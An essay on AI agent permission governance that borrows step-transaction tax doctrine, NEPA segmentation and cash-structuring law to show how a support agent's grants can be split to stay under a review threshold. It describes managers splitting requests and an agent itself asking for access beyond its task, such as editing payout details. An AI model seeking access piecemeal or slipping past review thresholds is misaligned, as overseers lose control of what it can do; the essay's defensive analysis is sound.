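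By 4 January 1971 the holding company owned all of Southern, and the next day it resolved to liquidate Southern. Security took over Southern's policies, along with enough assets to cover them, and agreed to pay the holding company $1,367,000 out of the premiums. Later that year the group bought a second insurer, Standard, in much the same way.

Life insurers could postpone tax on half of their underwriting profit by keeping it in a special account. The tax fell due when an insurer closed, unless its business passed to a successor through certain kinds of reorganisation. A reorganisation qualified only if the old owners kept a stake in the combined business. Security measured ownership from after the purchases, when the holding company owned all three insurers, so ownership did not change. The government measured it from before the purchases, and on that view the original shareholders of Southern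 and Standard had sold their shares for cash and kept no stake.

The court therefore had to decide whether the purchases and the liquidations were one transaction. It looked for "a reasoned economic justification standing alone" for each step and found none. The holding company could not have bought the insurers without the bank's money. The loan depended partly on the later agreements, because Security's payments would give the holding company the cash to repay it. Buying Southern made sense only if the liquidation and the transfer to Security followed, so the court combined the steps and Security lost its refund.

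### A company worth having without the gift

In the Ninth Circuit's *Linton v. United States* (2011), William and Stacy Linton put cash, securities and land into a family company and gave stakes in it to trusts for their four children. They valued the stakes at a 47% discount to the underlying assets, because the company's rules restricted who could own and control them. The IRS wanted to tax the Lintons without the discount, as if they had given the assets directly to the children.

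A lower court found that the steps met all three tests. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, holding that putting assets into such a company is an ordinary business activity that makes sense "with or without any subsequent gift". The company let the Lintons set the terms on which the family held the assets, and would have done so even if they had never given any of it away.

The Lintons did not win outright. Their lawyer had left the gift documents undated at a meeting on 22 January 2003 and filled in the date two or three months later, so the court sent the case back to establish whether the company had received the assets before the gifts took effect. It said a delay matters because the assets can change in value while the parents still own the whole company, and that this risk helps make the funding and the gift separate events.

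A short delay between steps may be enough to keep them separate. In the similar Heckerman case of 2009, described by MSSU (Missouri Southern State University), a court treated a $2.85 million cash transfer to a family company and gifts of stakes in that company as one transaction. But the IRS did not object to the discount on real estate that the family transferred two weeks before the related gift.

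### Less need to prove intent

The Ninth Circuit treated the taxpayer's intent as especially relevant to the end-result test. For the interdependence test, it relied on a "reasonable interpretation of objective facts" and compared the Lintons' steps with what people ordinarily do in business. In Security's case, too, the judges could see from the loan and insurance agreements how the steps depended on each other, without establishing what Ourso was thinking.

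This helps anyone reviewing an agent's permissions, because they can usually find out whether a payment tool works without a login, but finding out what a manager was planning in March is much harder.

Intent still plays some part in this test. In Security's case the court also reasoned that the parties would probably not have taken any of the steps without the others. Grossberg reads this as a statement about the taxpayer's intent. Keinan goes further, arguing that the interdependence and end-result tests generally give the same result in practice. That may be true in tax cases, where someone who takes a useless step usually has the next one in mind. The tests can differ more for permissions, because a manager can plan a series in which every grant is useful by itself.

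### Does the later step have to be compelled?

In 1994 Stephen Bowen proposed a narrower version of the test, which Grossberg discusses. Bowen thought the end-result test was too open-ended and wanted courts to abandon it. Under his version, courts would combine steps only if a binding commitment or economic compulsion forced the later step to follow the earlier one. Compulsion could come from a lawsuit, a foreclosure or an obligation in another agreement. Market forces and likely tax savings would not count, and a step with economic significance of its own would stay separate.

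Security's purchases would probably still fail Bowen's test, since the holding company had a bank loan to repay. But Grossberg objects that steps can depend on each other without anyone being forced to take them, and gives the McDonald's case as the best example. In 1973 McDonald's acquired the companies of a group of franchise owners it had fallen out with. The owners wanted cash, but McDonald's wanted to pay in shares for accounting reasons. They settled on unregistered shares, which the owners could include in a planned registration. If McDonald's delayed too long, the owners could force a registration once.

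The owners were not obliged to sell. They still held the shares when the price fell from $60 to $52, and they sold almost all of them after the October registration for more than $71 each. The court nevertheless treated the merger and the sale as one deal for cash, because the owners would not have agreed to the merger unless they could sell.

Grouping permissions only when one compels the next is also too narrow. Suppose a company gives its agent a login to the payment system but no tool for making payments. Nothing forces the company to add the tool, so Bowen would keep the two grants separate. But the login is useless until the company adds the tool, and an approver who sees only the login has no payments to assess.

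### When a team approves its own agent

The choice between Grossberg's two replacement tests would depend on how the parties are related. If they are independent, a court would combine steps when the parties' documents and conduct would lead a reasonable outsider to see a single deal. The court could also consider the parties' earlier dealings with each other. Independent parties have competing interests and tend to write down what they agree to, so their documents are fairly good evidence.

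Members of a family, or companies with the same owner, can rely on unwritten understandings. Grossberg therefore proposes a stricter test for them, under which each step needs its own economic justification. A court would ask whether unrelated businesses in a similar position would have taken the same steps, and it would not accept tax savings as a justification. The taxpayer could respond by showing that a step had substantial economic effects, or that the parties carried on their businesses for a significant time before taking the last step.

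The True family, whose case Grossberg uses, owned a ranching business and two oil companies. When the family wanted another ranch, one oil company bought the land and swapped it for the other's oil and gas leases. The land then passed through the family to the ranching business. The swap gave the first oil company new tax deductions on leases whose cost the other had already fully written off. The court saw no business reason for oil companies to be involved in buying ranch land.

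The same distinction is useful, by analogy, for permissions. If a support team has to ask a separate security team for access, the request leaves a record and the security team has some reason to object. A reviewer can start from what the two teams wrote. If the support team approves its own agent's requests, the record contains only what that team chose to put in it. The reviewer should then ask for a separate justification for each grant that addresses whether a team with no stake in the agent would have approved it if no others were coming.

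To help judge whether a grant is justified on its own, a reviewer could compare it with the access other teams' agents have for the same kind of work. Grossberg suggests that courts make a similar comparison by looking for comparable deals between unrelated businesses, as tax officials do when they check prices within a corporate group. If the support team cannot justify a grant on its own, the reviewer should treat it and the later grants that gave it a purpose as one change.

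Putting the approver in a different department may not be enough. Grossberg would also apply the stricter test to some deals between independent parties, where one party is indifferent to tax and the structure is mainly meant to reduce the other's tax bill. The indifferent party has little reason to resist. A help desk that grants whatever a manager asks for also has little reason to refuse, because it does not have to deal with the consequences of a bad grant.

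### Splitting a project in environmental review

US environmental law has its own version of this test. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, such as approving a pipeline. An agency could avoid a demanding study by dividing a project into parts that each look minor, which lawyers call segmentation. To prevent this, courts have asked whether each part has *independent utility*, meaning that it would be worth building even if the other parts never followed. (US air-pollution regulators use a related idea when they ask whether changes at a plant are "substantially related".)

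A court had to answer this kind of question in *Gas Transmission Northwest v. FERC*, a 2025 case about a gas pipeline. When the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) reviewed a project to expand the pipeline, it left out some replacement compressors it had already approved. Challengers argued that the review should have included them. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner report in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)* that the court accepted that the replacements were "separate, independent projects" and not two phases of a single action. The court decided only that FERC had drawn a reasonable line, without working out for itself where the project ended.

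The court gave FERC that latitude because of Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, a May 2025 Supreme Court decision about a railway that would carry oil out of Utah. According to O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues (2026) in *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies over the scope of a review. It also held that agencies need not study the effects of projects that are separate in time or place or fall outside their authority.

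The White House's Council on Environmental Quality also rescinded its government-wide NEPA regulations in 2025 and confirmed the decision in a final rule in January 2026. That leaves the statute, the Supreme Court's interpretation of it and each agency's own procedures (*NEPA's Shrinking Horizon*, 2026). FERC has since cut back its reviews of cumulative effects, and its head cited the Supreme Court's decision as the reason (Anchondo and Farah, *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews*, 2026).

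Challengers can still argue that an agency has split a project, but they are now unlikely to win. Danko and colleagues found four such claims in the federal appeals courts' 2025 decisions, three of them decided after Seven County, and the courts rejected all four. In one of those cases, the D.C. Circuit wrote that "the era of searching NEPA review is over", or at least should be (quoted by the American College of Environmental Lawyers, ACOEL 2025).

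An organisation that adopts the idea of independent utility should not also adopt the deference. FERC does not own the pipelines it reviews, but a team that approves its own agent's permissions benefits from defining the change narrowly. The limit based on authority would also work badly. In two of the four cases, courts let FERC ignore a related facility because another body was responsible for it. If the person who controls an agent's email access could ignore its power to issue refunds for the same reason, nobody would examine what the agent can do with the two together.

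### What use was each permission on the day?

A reviewer applies the test to the six grants in the running example by considering each one as of the date it was made, together with the permissions the agent already had, and assuming that no more grants followed.

| Grant | Use on the day, if no more grants followed | Pointless without a later grant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read customer accounts | Draft replies can refer to a customer's actual orders | No |
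| 2. Send routine replies without approval | Staff no longer have to check routine messages | No |
| 3. Issue refunds up to $50, with approval | Staff approve refunds instead of entering them | Probably not |
| 4. Issue refunds up to $200, without approval | Customers get small refunds immediately | No |
| 5. Edit customers' payout details | Customers can replace an old bank account | No |
| 6. Run overnight, unattended | Customers get answers at night | No |

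Under this test, a reviewer combines two grants only if the earlier one would have been pointless without the later one. Running overnight is more useful because the agent can already send replies, but the permission to send replies was useful before that, since the agent had been using it during the day for three months. If building on an earlier grant were enough, a reviewer would have to combine almost every new permission with everything the agent already had.

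Grant 3 is the hardest to judge. If approving a refund takes staff as long as entering it themselves, the grant saved no work, and its main purpose may have been to prepare for removing the approval. The approver might not know this on 20 April, but by 15 May, when the team asks for grant 4, the reviewer can check 25 days of records. If staff hardly used the agent for refunds in that time, the reviewer has good reason to combine the two grants. If they used it every day, grant 3 had value of its own, as the Lintons' company did before the gifts.

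Grants 3 and 4 together still score only 7 points, so even a strict reviewer would not require a full review. As with the binding-commitment test, the result does not depend on whether anyone planned the series. A planner can avoid the test by giving each request some immediate use.

The test works better on a permission that someone has divided into technical parts. Suppose the company gives the agent a login to the payment system, worth 5 points, and a week later a refund tool, also worth 5. Neither does anything without the other, so the reviewer would combine them, reach 10 points and hold a full review.

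A careful approver might have refused the login, since standard security practice is to give a system only the access it needs for its current work. The team would then have to ask for the login and the tool together. The test is more useful when different people approve the two parts and each assumes the other is already in place.

### Useful apart, dangerous together

Joshua Rosenberg, another critic Grossberg discusses, complained that the interdependence test sometimes separates steps that belong together and combines steps that don't. Both problems arise with permissions.

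Grants 4 and 5 belong together in a safety review, but the test keeps them separate because issuing small refunds and editing payout details are each useful without the other. If the agent can do both, a fraudster who persuaded it that they were the customer could have a refund sent to their own account, with no member of staff involved.

The test misses this danger because it was designed for a different problem. In tax law, a step with no use of its own is suspicious because the most likely reason for taking it is to save tax. Usefulness therefore helps a court work out what the parties were really doing. But a useful permission is no safer than a useless one, and the agent will probably use it more often. For a safety review, it makes more sense to ask what the agent can do with both permissions that it could not do with either alone. The company would also need a way to score the combination,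 because grants 4 and 5 add up to only 8 points.

The opposite mistake is less serious. Suppose the company lets the agent search a large archive of public help articles and, in a separate grant, lets it open them. Search results are little use if the agent can't open the articles, and it would struggle to find the right article without searching. A reviewer applying the test would combine the two grants, although anyone can read the articles on the company's website. Each grant scores 2 points, for a total of 4, so combining them has no effect.

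Adding up points for each permission is more likely to trigger an unnecessary review when a harmless task needs many technical permissions. If looking up a help article took five permissions, at 2 points each, the company would have to hold a full review of an agent that reads public web pages. It could avoid this by giving one score to the ability the permissions create, instead of scoring each permission and adding up the points. The same method would give the login and the refund tool a single score, based on the refunds they make possible.

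## The end-result test

A manager can get around the interdependence test by giving every permission some immediate use, but this doesn't work against the end-result test. Under that test, courts combine steps if the parties intended them from the outset as parts of a plan to reach one result, even if every step is useful on its own. Judges often take their definition of the test from the Court of Claims' *King Enter. Inc. v. U.S* (1969), usually known as King Enterprises.

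### A merger that nobody had promised

In 1951 ten regional coffee companies, including the one later renamed King Enterprises, set up Tenco to make instant coffee for them. By 1959 Tenco was the second-largest producer in the United States, but its shareholders were arguing about prices and growth. Minute Maid, which sold frozen orange juice, had a bad year in 1957 after a freeze and wanted a steadier income. Tenco's board turned down three offers. On 3 September 1959 the shareholders agreed to sell all their shares to Minute Maid for $3 million in cash, $2.55 million in promissory notes and Minute Maid shares worth about $5.8 million.

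Minute Maid was not obliged to merge with Tenco and could have kept it as a subsidiary. But on 24 November its general counsel recommended merging four subsidiaries, including Tenco, into the parent. The Tenco merger took effect in the spring of 1960.

If the share sale stood alone, King owed tax at 25% on its whole gain of $1,027,611, or about $256,900. If the sale and the merger were one reorganisation, King could postpone the tax on its Minute Maid shares and treat the $520,894 it received in cash and notes as a dividend. Companies could deduct 85% of a dividend and paid 52% tax on the rest, so King had paid only:

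$520,894 × 15% × 52% ≈ $40,630.

King therefore wanted the court to combine the steps. The government wanted them treated separately and pointed out that Minute Maid had never committed itself to a merger. The court replied that in *Gordon* the Supreme Court had required a binding commitment only for a particular kind of corporate division.

The government also argued that Minute Maid had not intended a merger in September, and the documents gave this some support. None from before the sale mentioned a plan to merge Tenco, and in December Minute Maid told the US securities regulator that the deal was a purchase and sale. But the court gave more weight to other "tell-tale facts". Merging subsidiaries to save money was the general counsel's "pet idea", and he had discussed it with Minute Maid's president before the Tenco deal. The merger would save about $50,000 in duplicate costs and raise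 the tax value of Tenco's foreign shareholdings by about $750,000, which would reduce the taxable gain on a later sale. The court concluded that the plan was already more than a half-formed idea in September, though Minute Maid had not announced it.

These facts show that a merger was likely, but they are weaker evidence that Minute Maid had already decided on one. The court inferred the decision from the company's incentives, its earlier discussions and how quickly it acted.

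### When a good reason is not enough

In the Tenth Circuit's *True v. United States* (1999), the court didn't have to infer intent, because the family that bought ranch land through its oil companies admitted it had always meant the land to end up with its ranching business. The family argued that the indirect route still had a business purpose. The parents owned 96.5% of the oil company that bought the land but only 73.9% of the ranching business, so they bore more of the cost than they would have in a direct purchase.

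The court accepted that explanation and combined the steps anyway. The parents' larger contribution was a reason to finance the purchase in a particular way, but the family still intended the same result. The court added that the end-result test depends on whether the taxpayer arranged several steps to reach a particular result, not on whether they intended to avoid tax, which is lawful. A taxpayer who wants one step treated separately has to show that they were aiming for that step's result when they took it.

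The same family did better with a second set of transactions, in which two of its companies acquired oil and gas leases and passed them to its oil producers. Henry True testified that the leases could have gone to any of several family companies or to an outsider. The record showed that when the family acquired a lease, it did not know which producer would receive it. A lower court had combined the steps without a trial, but the Tenth Circuit sent that part of the case back because the family's intention was genuinely in dispute.

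If courts' reasoning carries over to permissions, grants can be combined even when each has a useful purpose. In the running example, all six grants to the support agent save time or help customers. A reviewer would still combine them if a manager planned them in March as steps toward an autonomous refund agent, even if the manager wasn't trying to avoid a full review. A manager who splits the project because the software will arrive in stages intends the same end result as one who splits it to stay under 10 points.

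### Two groups of McDonald's owners

Intention is harder to establish when people could have taken the same steps with or without a plan. In two cases, restaurant owners merged their companies into McDonald's in exchange for shares and sold nearly all the shares within months. Neither group had promised to sell. As in Security's case, the tax treatment depended on the old owners keeping a stake, so it mattered whether the sale was part of the original deal.

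The Seventh Circuit's *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois, Inc. v. C. I. R* (1982) concerned the Garb-Stern group, franchise owners who had fallen out with McDonald's and wanted cash. They merged with McDonald's on 1 April 1973 and sold their shares in October. The Tax Court's *Penrod, Robert A., et al. v. Comm* (1987) concerned Jack Penrod, two of his brothers and a brother-in-law, who ran 16 restaurants in Florida. They merged with McDonald's on 15 May 1975 and sold 90% of their shares the following January. The shares in both deals were unregistered, so their sale to the public was restricted until McDonald's registered them with the securities regulator.

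| Evidence of intention | Garb-Stern group | Penrod group |
|---|---|---|
| Payment the owners wanted | Cash | Jack Penrod never asked for cash |
| Right to have the shares registered | Essential to the deal | Their lawyer's usual practice; they had not asked for it |
| First chance to sell | Stayed in the planned June registration as the price fell from $60 to $52 | Made no request in August, when the price was about $44 |
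| Later conduct | Sold once McDonald's went ahead with a registration | In October, Jack planned to keep about $2 million of shares; by December the group had decided to sell nearly everything |
| Time from merger to sale | Six months | Eight months |
| Court's decision | One transaction | Two transactions |

The time between merger and sale was similar in both cases, so it does not explain the different results. The Garb-Stern group had insisted on being able to sell and was ready to do so while the price was falling. The Penrods had not negotiated for cash and did not use their first opportunity to get it.

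The IRS had a plausible case against Jack Penrod. He had been planning a rival restaurant chain, Wuv's, since 1974, and he incorporated it the day after the merger. The IRS argued he had always meant to sell his McDonald's shares to pay for it. But Jack had calculated he could open 30 restaurants with $1.5 million of his own funds, and in October he arranged to borrow up to $2 million. The Tax Court therefore believed he had expected to keep the shares while running Wuv's. It attributed the sale to later events. His relatives had stayed on at McDonald's, hoping for franchises of their own, until the relationship broke down, and the share price rose to $58 by November.

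The decision is still debatable. Someone who had always meant to sell might also have waited for the price to recover from $44. The Tax Court admitted that it did not know why the Penrods had waited. Their conduct was consistent with both explanations, so the negotiations and Jack's borrowing plans mattered more.

A court would no longer need to make this comparison for a similar merger. The IRS's *Continuity of Interest and Continuity of Business Enterprise* (1998) introduced final regulations for transactions after 28 January 1998, with some exceptions for earlier agreements. Mondaq (2003) explains that under these regulations, later share sales disqualify a merger only if the buyer is the company that issued the shares or a related party. Former owners can therefore sell to the public even if they planned to from the start.

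Courts have continued to use the end-result test for other transactions. Grossberg describes a 2011 Tax Court case in which a Brazilian retailer contributed its customers' overdue debts to a partnership and soon withdrew, leaving US investors to claim the losses. The court found that the tax benefits depended on the retailer's "carefully choreographed entry and exit".

### How far a plan can reach

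Other critics share Bowen's complaint that the test is too open-ended. People often intend to do many things when they take a first step, and Rosenberg objected that the test gives almost no basis for showing that any two of them are separate. Levine and Haxton's *'The End Result Test' Revisited, Part 1* examines how the US tax authorities have responded to arguments for sharply restricting or prohibiting the test in corporate share deals.

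The Tax Court acknowledged in Penrod that a test based on intention can make tax planning less certain, but noted that the test is flexible and depends on the substance of a deal.

The problem of how to describe the result remains. In the Lintons' case, the Ninth Circuit described the result as giving their children stakes in a family company, which was what the couple had done. If the court had described it as giving the children the underlying assets, the company would have looked like an unnecessary step.

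Descriptions matter just as much for permissions. Suppose a manager planned for the support agent to "issue refunds up to $200 without staff". That requires access to customer accounts and the two refund permissions (grants 1, 3 and 4), which total 9 points. If the plan was to "handle refund requests from first message to payment", the agent also needs grant 2, to send replies, and the total becomes 12. The company would hold a full review only under the second description. "Improve customer service" would cover all six grants and almost anything else the team might request. A reviewer should therefore describe the result as a specific task and list the permissions it needs, using the manager's own records where possible.

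Another objection is that the test can affect someone who knew nothing about the plan. King's vice president assumed Minute Maid would run Tenco as a division and learned of the merger only from a notice to Minute Maid's shareholders. After the IRS relied on King Enterprises in two 2001 rulings, Jeffrey Kwall and Kristina Maynard responded in 2004 with *Dethroning King Enterprises*, which Grossberg discusses. They argue that one party's later act should not change another party's tax if the other neither knew nor should have known it would happen. The merger lowered King's tax, but in another case a buyer's private plan could raise the seller's.

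Jasper Cummings defended the decision in 2005. He would combine the steps if one party really had the plan and could reasonably be required to report the deal as a single transaction. All the parties would then have to report it that way, whether or not they had known of the plan. Kwall and Maynard replied that year with an article called *We Still Don't Like King Enterprises*.

Kwall and Maynard have the better argument for taxes, because sellers cannot calculate what they owe if it depends on a buyer's private plans. Cummings's approach suits permissions better. If an approver discovers in May that a manager planned the whole series, the approver owes nothing. The company only has to examine the agent, and it has good reason to do so if an approver did not know what they were helping to build. If the company also punishes people for splitting requests, it should punish only those who knew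 about the plan.

The test can also let each side of a deal claim the tax treatment that suits it. King postponed tax on its shares by calling the deal a reorganisation, while Minute Maid treated it as a taxable purchase and claimed a higher tax value for Tenco's assets. The Penrods reported a tax-deferred merger, while McDonald's reported a purchase. The government has been inconsistent too, arguing against combining the steps in the Garb-Stern case and for combining them in Penrod, and it lost both times. Cummings's requirement that all parties report a deal in the same way would at least stop a buyer and seller from relying on opposite accounts.

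A team asking for permissions could do something similar. It might describe the refund tool as the third stage of an automation programme in its budget request, but as a small, self-contained change worth 3 points in its permission request. The company should hold the team to one description for both purposes.

### Whose plan counts?

The person who requests a permission, the person who approves it and their managers may have different intentions. In Penrod, the Tax Court looked mainly at Jack's intentions because he owned at least 60% of each company and had negotiated for the whole group. The equivalent for an agent is whoever directs its development, even if that person never submits a request.

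Six employees could each make an honest request without knowing that their department head had assigned it as part of a larger plan, so a reviewer who questioned only those six would not discover the plan. If the company follows King Enterprises, the approver does not need to have known about the plan either for the grants to count as one change.

Senior management's ambitions are less useful evidence unless they are specific. A company-wide instruction to "use more AI" does not identify a particular permission. It is like the True family acquiring leases without knowing where they would go. An instruction to automate all refunds below $200 by July is much closer to the family's plan for its ranch land.

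An organisation's plan may also be hard to find in any one person's mind. Calvin Johnson, a tax scholar whom Grossberg quotes, pointed out in 1997 that corporations have no minds. Courts have to infer a company's intentions from what its officers say and do, and when millions of dollars are at stake, the officers have good reason to keep an inconvenient plan to themselves.

The agent itself may write a plan or draft permission requests, and it may ask for more access than its task needs. If its plan lists account access, a refund tool and the ability to edit payout details, a reviewer can treat the plan as evidence of what the agent is likely to attempt without deciding whether an AI model can have intentions. When requests for those permissions arrive one by one, the reviewer should consider them together, even if no employee read the plan. But the agent may not follow its plan, so a permission's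 absence from the plan is weak evidence that the agent will not seek it.

### What would prove a plan

The best evidence of intent is a document written before the first grant. A February design document that describes a support agent issuing refunds overnight is almost as good as the True family's admission. A ticket from May can show what the team intended in May, but it is much weaker evidence of what the team intended in March.

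Budgets are useful evidence because people usually write them for other purposes. If the support department's budget, written in February, stops paying for refund staff from July, the department must have expected something else to do their work, just as Minute Maid's expected savings suggested that it meant to merge with Tenco. If the budget keeps the refund staff all year, that suggests the opposite, as Jack Penrod's plan to keep $2 million of shares did.

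Routine paperwork is weaker evidence of intent. The Penrods' lawyer asked for registration rights in every deal of this kind, so those rights were weak evidence of what the family wanted. Similarly, if a company's request form always includes a line about "possible future automation", a reviewer should not treat that line as a plan.

The reviewer can also look at how the team behaved between requests. If the team asked for grant 4 without checking how refunds had worked under grant 3, it had probably already decided to remove the approval. If it studied the results and asked only after customers complained about delays, the request looks more like the Penrods' later decision to sell.

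The date of the plan determines which grants belong to it. Suppose the manager first thinks of an autonomous refund agent on 10 April. Grants 1 and 2 came earlier, so the test does not cover them. Grants 3 to 6 total 14 points. If the reviewer counts only permissions already granted or formally requested, the total reaches 11 with grant 5 on 8 June, and the full review is due then. If the manager had planned the series by 10 March, the review would have been due on 15 May, when grant 4 takes the total to 12.

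But all this evidence becomes less reliable once people know reviewers look for it. A manager who wants to avoid a full review can leave the plan out of the design document and explain it in a meeting instead. People who keep careful records would then face more reviews than people who write nothing down.

### Leaving intention out

An organisation could drop intention from the test. A reviewer would compare the agent's current permissions with its baseline permissions and ask whether the organisation would have required a full review if someone had requested all the added permissions at once.

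Under the end-result test, a full review is due if the grants in the plan add up to at least the review threshold, T. Under the version without intention, it is due if

S ≥ T,

where S is the size of the whole difference between the agent's present permissions and the baseline. If the company simply adds up points, S is the total for every grant still in force. S could also include what the permissions allow in combination, if the company has a way to measure it.

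The two versions give different results for the same six grants, depending on how the series came about.

| How the series came about | End-result test | Version without intention |
|---|---|---|
| A manager planned all six by 10 March, and the records show it | Full review due on 15 May | Full review due on 15 May |
| A manager planned all six but left no evidence | No full review | Full review due on 15 May |
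| A manager formed the plan on 10 April, and the records show it | Full review due on 8 June | Full review due on 15 May |
| Six people acted separately | No full review | Full review due on 15 May |

The version of the test that ignores intention catches permissions that accumulate without a plan, and nobody can avoid it by hiding a plan. The reviewer needs only a list of the agent's permissions, which is much easier to check than a manager's state of mind. This version can also cover changes that came from outside the company, such as Anthropic switching Claude Code to auto mode.

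This version also accounts for permissions the company has withdrawn. If the company withdrew the agent's permission to send its own replies and then approved grant 4, the total on 15 May would be 9 points instead of 12, and no full review would be due.

Courts don't look only at the end result. The definition in King Enterprises also requires an intention "from the outset", and the two McDonald's cases show how much that requirement matters. Both groups of owners gave up their restaurants and ended up with mostly cash, so a court that considered only the result would have treated them alike. The Tax Court kept the Penrods' steps separate because it believed they had changed their minds.

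That difference matters in tax law for good reason. If the final position were enough, an unexpected decision to sell could change the tax on a merger that the owners had completed months earlier. If the owners already intended to sell when they merged, that intention connects the two events. Removing the test of intention does not always lead courts to combine more steps. The 1998 regulations, for example, made the owners' plans irrelevant in most cases by letting the merger keep its tax treatment after the sale.

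The reason for requiring intention is weaker for permissions. A full review in May examines an agent that is running now and does not penalize anyone for a decision made in March. The agent's access is equally dangerous whether or not anyone planned it. The company may need to know what someone intended when deciding whether to discipline them, but it can review the agent without knowing.

The main drawback of this version is that it never treats two grants to the same agent as separate, which is the extreme case of Rosenberg's complaint. An agent with ten minor permissions worth 1 point each would need a full review even if the permissions were unrelated. The person who requested the tenth would have to wait for the review, although their request was no larger than the other nine. Unless the company set a new baseline after the review, the eleventh request would trigger another.

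## Deliberate splitting and unplanned accumulation

Under a rule that ignores intention, the support agent gets a full review on 15 May, regardless of the history of its six grants. The three legal tests and any decision to discipline someone do depend on that history. The same permissions can build up in at least four ways, which differ in who, if anyone, wants the agent to have them all.

A manager who wants an autonomous refund agent may ask for it in pieces to avoid a full review. The requests may also go to different people, so that the head of support approves automatic replies, finance approves refunds and IT approves overnight running, but none of them sees the other requests. Sometimes the agent itself may ask, as when it finds that a customer's bank account has closed, requests permission to edit payout details and finishes the job. Or staff may turn off approval for one kind of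 message after another because the drafts have been good.

| How the permissions build up | Who intends the total | What the records would probably show |
|---|---|---|
| One requester splits a request | The requester | The same person or team behind every request; a large request withdrawn and replaced by smaller ones; sizes just under the threshold |
| Several approvers each see one part | Nobody, or a requester whose plan the approvers don't know | Approvals in different departments' systems, each with a sensible reason and no mention of the others |
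| An agent asks for what its next task needs | Nobody | Requests written by the agent in the middle of a task, often just after an error |
| Users relax their checks | Nobody | Few formal requests; changed settings, saved allow rules and quicker approvals |

The last column is an inference, not a research finding. The cases can overlap, since a manager who splits a request has a reason to send the pieces to different approvers.

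### Two US rules about cash

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its regulations require US banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. As with the company's 10-point threshold, people know what number to stay below. US law also requires banks to add up smaller transactions, and it punishes customers who split transactions to avoid a report.

*§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, in the online code of federal regulations (eCFR), requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 paid in, or more than $10,000 taken out, in one business day. A shopkeeper who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon triggers a report even if the shop just had good sales that day. Using two branches makes no difference, because all of a bank's domestic branches count as one institution.

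Congress passed the anti-structuring statute in 1986 in response to drug money laundering, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*. "Structuring" means breaking up a transaction to avoid the report. The statute covers splits that the adding-up rule misses, such as deposits on different days or at different banks, but only if the customer made them to avoid the report.

| | Adding up cash | Punishing splitting |
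|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The bank | Prosecutors |
| The customer's reason for using small amounts | Irrelevant | Must be to avoid the report |
| What counts together | One business day, at all of one bank's US branches | Any days and any banks |
| What follows | The bank files a report | A fine, prison or both |

The adding-up rule depends on what the bank knows, so it could miss many split deposits if each cashier sees only one. The casino version, in CustomsMobile's *§ 1021.313*, makes it harder to claim ignorance because a casino counts as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, including from the casino's books and logs. A company could apply the same principle to permissions and treat itself as knowing about a grant if any of its approvers does.

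A window of one business day would be far too short for permissions, since the support agent's six grants all fall on different days. A related rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), for businesses that receive cash, also links payments by what they are for, covering instalments on a single transaction or on two or more related ones.

### Ratzlaf's cashier's checks

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a Nevada casino. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), he returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. An official told him that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so Ratzlaf bought checks for $9,500, each from a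 different bank. At some banks he and his wife asked for two checks but cancelled when they learned that the bank would have to report the purchase.

Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the money to avoid the reports. The trial judge told the jury that prosecutors didn't have to prove he knew that splitting was itself illegal, and the jury convicted him. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction by five votes to four. The penalty at that time applied only to people who broke the statute "willfully", and the majority held that this required prosecutors to prove he knew.

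The majority reasoned that a person could split cash without knowing it is wrong. For example, a business owner might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Other people might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide money from a former spouse. The dissenting justices replied that Ratzlaf's conduct was hardly innocent, because he knew about the reports and had set out to defeat them.

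The U.S. Department of Justice says the decision forced the dismissal of many pending cases, because investigators had generally not collected evidence of what defendants knew about the law. Congress removed the willfulness requirement for structuring prosecutions effective 23 September 1994, about eight months after the ruling. The current penalty clause, in FindLaw's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, applies to "whoever violates this section" and allows up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

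Prosecutors no longer have to prove that a defendant knew the law, but they still have to prove purpose. A shop that deposits $9,000 in takings each day leaves the same deposit slips as someone who deposits $45,000 of savings in equal parts over five days, so prosecutors need other evidence to tell them apart. There was plenty in Ratzlaf's case, where the casino had told him about the threshold, he cancelled purchases that would have led to a report, and his checks were all $500 below the limit.

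A reviewer who suspects that a manager has split a permission request will usually have less evidence. The closest equivalent to the cancelled checks would be a 12-point request that the manager withdrew and replaced with two 6-point requests. Nothing like that happened with the support agent, whose grants were all well below the threshold. Small requests can also be innocent, because a cautious team would expand an agent's authority a little at a time and see how each change worked.

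An organisation could copy both cash rules by adding up grants regardless of their purpose, and investigating purpose only when considering discipline. It should also tell staff that it forbids splitting. The US Treasury proposed requiring banks to warn customers about the anti-structuring statute, but withdrew the proposal in 1989.

### Why people approve small changes

An approver who sees every request may still approve a series of changes that they would have refused as a single change. The law professor Eugene Volokh offered an explanation in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, a 2003 article about legislation, and later reprinted the relevant part on The Volokh Conspiracy as *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)*.

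Volokh notes that people have limited time for policy questions and prefer to spend it on big ones. Most people asked about a ban on .50-caliber rifles, which are rare, would say they didn't much care. If they needed an opinion, they might adopt the view of a politician or organisation they usually trust, because the question doesn't seem worth the effort of forming their own. Journalists also lose interest by the sixth or seventh step in a sequence. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Desire to Avoid Seeming Extremist*, he adds that people may worry about looking extreme or petty if they object to something minor.

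On this account, the change happens because people pay too little attention to each step and are never asked to decide on the whole. Nobody needs to be persuaded, unlike in slippery slopes where one step changes people's minds about the next.

The same thing could happen to permission requests. On 8 June an approver with 30 requests waiting sees one for 4 points, from a team that has caused no trouble. Spending an hour on it would seem excessive, and refusing to let customers update their bank details would look petty, so the approver trusts the team's judgement and approves it. By July the agent is familiar, and the request to run it overnight may get even less attention.

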